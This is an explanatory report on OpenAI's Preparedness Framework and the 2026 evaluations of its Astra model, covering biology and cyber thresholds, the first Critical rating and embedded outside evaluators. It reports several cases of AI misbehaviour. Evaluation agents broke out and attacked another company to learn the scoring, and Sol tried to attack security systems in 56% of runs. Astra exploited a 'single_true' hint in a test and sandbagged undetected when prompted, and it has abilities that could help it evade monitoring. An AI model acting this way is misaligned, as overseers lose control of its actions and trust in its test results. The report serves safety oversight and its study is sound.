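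Test scores don't automatically determine whether OpenAI releases a model. OpenAI calls its pass marks "indicative thresholds", and its leadership has to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't specify how certain it must be that its safeguards work. It also found the new version clearer than the old one about how tests and safeguards fit together.

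OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* attributed this flexibility to competitive pressure. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. There is some logic to this, since a safeguard prevents less harm once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But OpenAI itself would decide whether the change was justified, while having a commercial reason to make it.

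The 2025 version no longer tracks persuasion, which OpenAI argued did not fit its definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, rejected this argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, pointing out that the first version had described a Critical model as one that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. He accepted that society has to deal with much of the problem but didn't think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility.

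In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. It has risk tiers for "harmful manipulation", so a risk close to persuasion is back in the company's policies, though not in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. In August, the company said it would revise the Preparedness Framework too.

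### High in biology, as a precaution

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and operate a computer, as High capability in biology. It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution.

More than a year later, the rating for a much more capable model was still precautionary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes four tests of whether the model knows what a novice would struggle to learn in a laboratory. For three of them, OpenAI set the pass mark at roughly the score that the best fifth of experts reach. For the fourth, which tests tacit knowledge, it set the pass mark at 80%, the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question.

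| Test | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA (correcting published procedures) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (correcting unpublished procedures) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. This put Astra above 80% on the tacit-knowledge test, where its scores are equivalent to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals out of 60 questions. If refusals had not counted automatically, Astra would have needed to know the answers to 10 of those 16 to reach 80%. That is plausible, since it was right on 38 of the 44 questions it answered, but the refused questions may have been harder.

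Astra passed three of the four tests when refusals were counted. OpenAI thinks two of those three, the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, may be saturated and is considering retiring them. That would leave two tests, one of which Astra passed.

The human baselines also come from small samples of nineteen scientists for ProtocolQA and twelve for TroubleshootingBench. A few unusually good or bad participants could have moved the pass mark by several points, but Astra's margins are wide enough that this probably didn't change any of the results.

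A larger uncertainty is whether written answers predict what novices can do. Active Site's laboratory trial gave reason to doubt that they do, and OpenAI accepts that further laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". Until then caution is sensible, but the High rating is weak evidence that Astra would help a novice make a weapon.

The four tests for the Critical threshold measure whether a model can predict the effects of changes to proteins and viruses. Astra missed the pass mark on all four. OpenAI admits that most of these marks were difficult to set, and for three it relied partly on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. None of the tests involves designing a dangerous pathogen, so OpenAI has to infer that ability from related skills.

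### The first Critical rating

Test results had their clearest effect on a release in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It explained the decision in *Path to Astra* (2026).

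Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the score was inflated because some of the flaws were in the training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. Staff therefore built a version of the test containing only flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

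The strongest evidence came from tests that resembled the work of a security researcher. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and standard tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. It broke into a widely used browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also found a way, within 12 hours, to take control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

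Whether this meets OpenAI's definition of Critical is debatable. A model can meet it by developing working attacks, without human help, on "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's experts described success against a browser and an operating system. Irregular, a security firm that tested Astra for OpenAI, reported that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, up from 34 for Sol. The firm saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A model can also meet the definition with a new end-to-end attack on hardened targets, and the browser test comes closer to that. OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell short of the rating, but it did not.

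Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and began monitoring all use of the model with tools. At launch on 3 September, just under four weeks after the first warning, only a small group of testers was to have access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that OpenAI admitted the limits would also prevent some legitimate work by organisations trying to defend themselves.

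The test results were only one reason for the delay. In August, METR found that agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July had broken out and attacked another company, mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both this incident and Astra's early results as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It might have done much of this after the incident even if Astra had scored badly. The limits on cybersecurity access are easier to trace to the capability tests.

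All of this is OpenAI's own account, but it shows the company accepting costs it would have avoided with a lower rating. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it introduced for training and testing adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

### Which of the team's tests count

The framework tests for Astra include MLE-bench but not the other four public tests from Patwardhan's team: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer, PaperBench and GDPval. OpenAI uses a revised version of MLE-bench as evidence on AI self-improvement. It has 72 machine-learning problems, including the most informative of the original tasks and new ones from 2025 and 2026.

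GDPval's absence makes sense because none of the framework's three tracked categories covers AI's effect on jobs or the economy. A model that writes good legal briefs isn't dangerous by the framework's definition. OpenAI has used GDPval to report progress, and a high score does not trigger any safeguards.

The framework tests still reflect Patwardhan's idea of testing models on real work. One uses 41 bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78% of them, which OpenAI considers below the High threshold. That is a demanding standard, because a model that can fix that many could already save researchers a lot of time, although research also involves choosing what to study and running much larger experiments.

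OpenAI also dropped two cybersecurity tests for Astra because they were saturated. It had already replaced an older set of self-improvement tests, one of which contained problems that no model could have solved under the test conditions. In February, Glaese and Watkins had told Latent Space about similar trouble with SWE-bench Verified.

One of the biology tests that OpenAI is retiring had a different fault. The model had to pick out working proteins from five candidates without being told how many worked. Some early versions of Astra inferred that only one did, because the name of a setting in the test environment included "single_true". OpenAI noticed this only because it read the transcripts and not just the scores.

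Replacing worn-out tests is necessary, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether one model is more dangerous than the last. OpenAI reduces the problem by also running the new tests on Sol and reporting results from the old biology tests one last time.

### How far outsiders can check

The Michael Dukakis Institute objects that "Critical" is "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI", so nobody outside the company can tell how it compares with another developer's rating. It wants a public registry of which systems have crossed important capability thresholds and on what evidence. It also credits OpenAI with unusually good disclosure, including of facts against the company's interest.

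Outside testers can check some of the results before release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that government institutes and independent laboratories had tested early versions of its o3 model. For Astra, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio measured 57.8% on its virology test, excluding refusals, close to OpenAI's figure. This confirms the score but doesn't show whether 31% is the right pass mark.

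Capability tests also depend on the model performing as well as it can. In adversarial tests, OpenAI pushed Astra to underperform on purpose, and OpenAI's monitors did not detect this. The UK's AI Security Institute separately found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute did not have time to finish testing Astra as an agent, so it made no claim about whether the model would succeed in evading monitoring. OpenAI adds that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security restrictions overall. But if future models underperform without being told to, a low score will no longer be good evidence that a model is safe.

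In response to the July incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given very hard hacking tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, tested without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

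Accounts also differ on who does this work at OpenAI. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Evaluators inside the company

Testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late for some dangers. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety lab Apollo Research, argues that such tests could not have caught the July incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the most serious risks may come from models that a company uses internally long before it sells them. These risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. An outside tester who sees only the finished product cannot assess the internal use or the procedures, so Apollo wants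 evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run that the company's tests and monitors missed. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

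The terms limit what the evaluators can publish. Transluce, a nonprofit, explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that OpenAI may ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction because Apollo's case for embedding rests largely on the risks of such models. But OpenAI isn't paying Transluce, and the full findings will go to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

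Apollo can report what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI withholds evidence, Apollo can explain how that affects its conclusions. Readers would then know that evidence is missing, but might not be able to judge how much it matters.

Several researchers think this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, who she said "help you find your blind spots", and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice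 of evaluators and its decision to act without being forced to, but agreed that it had not kept the pledge (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

OpenAI replied to NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The critics are right that the access is narrower than Altman promised, but outside testers now get more than they had before, including records from training and the models' unedited reasoning.

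These first assessments focus on whether models behave as intended and whether monitoring works. They will not directly check the judgements behind Astra's ratings, such as the pass marks in biology or the decision that a score of 78% on research debugging is below High. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI began only in early December 2026, and the two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.
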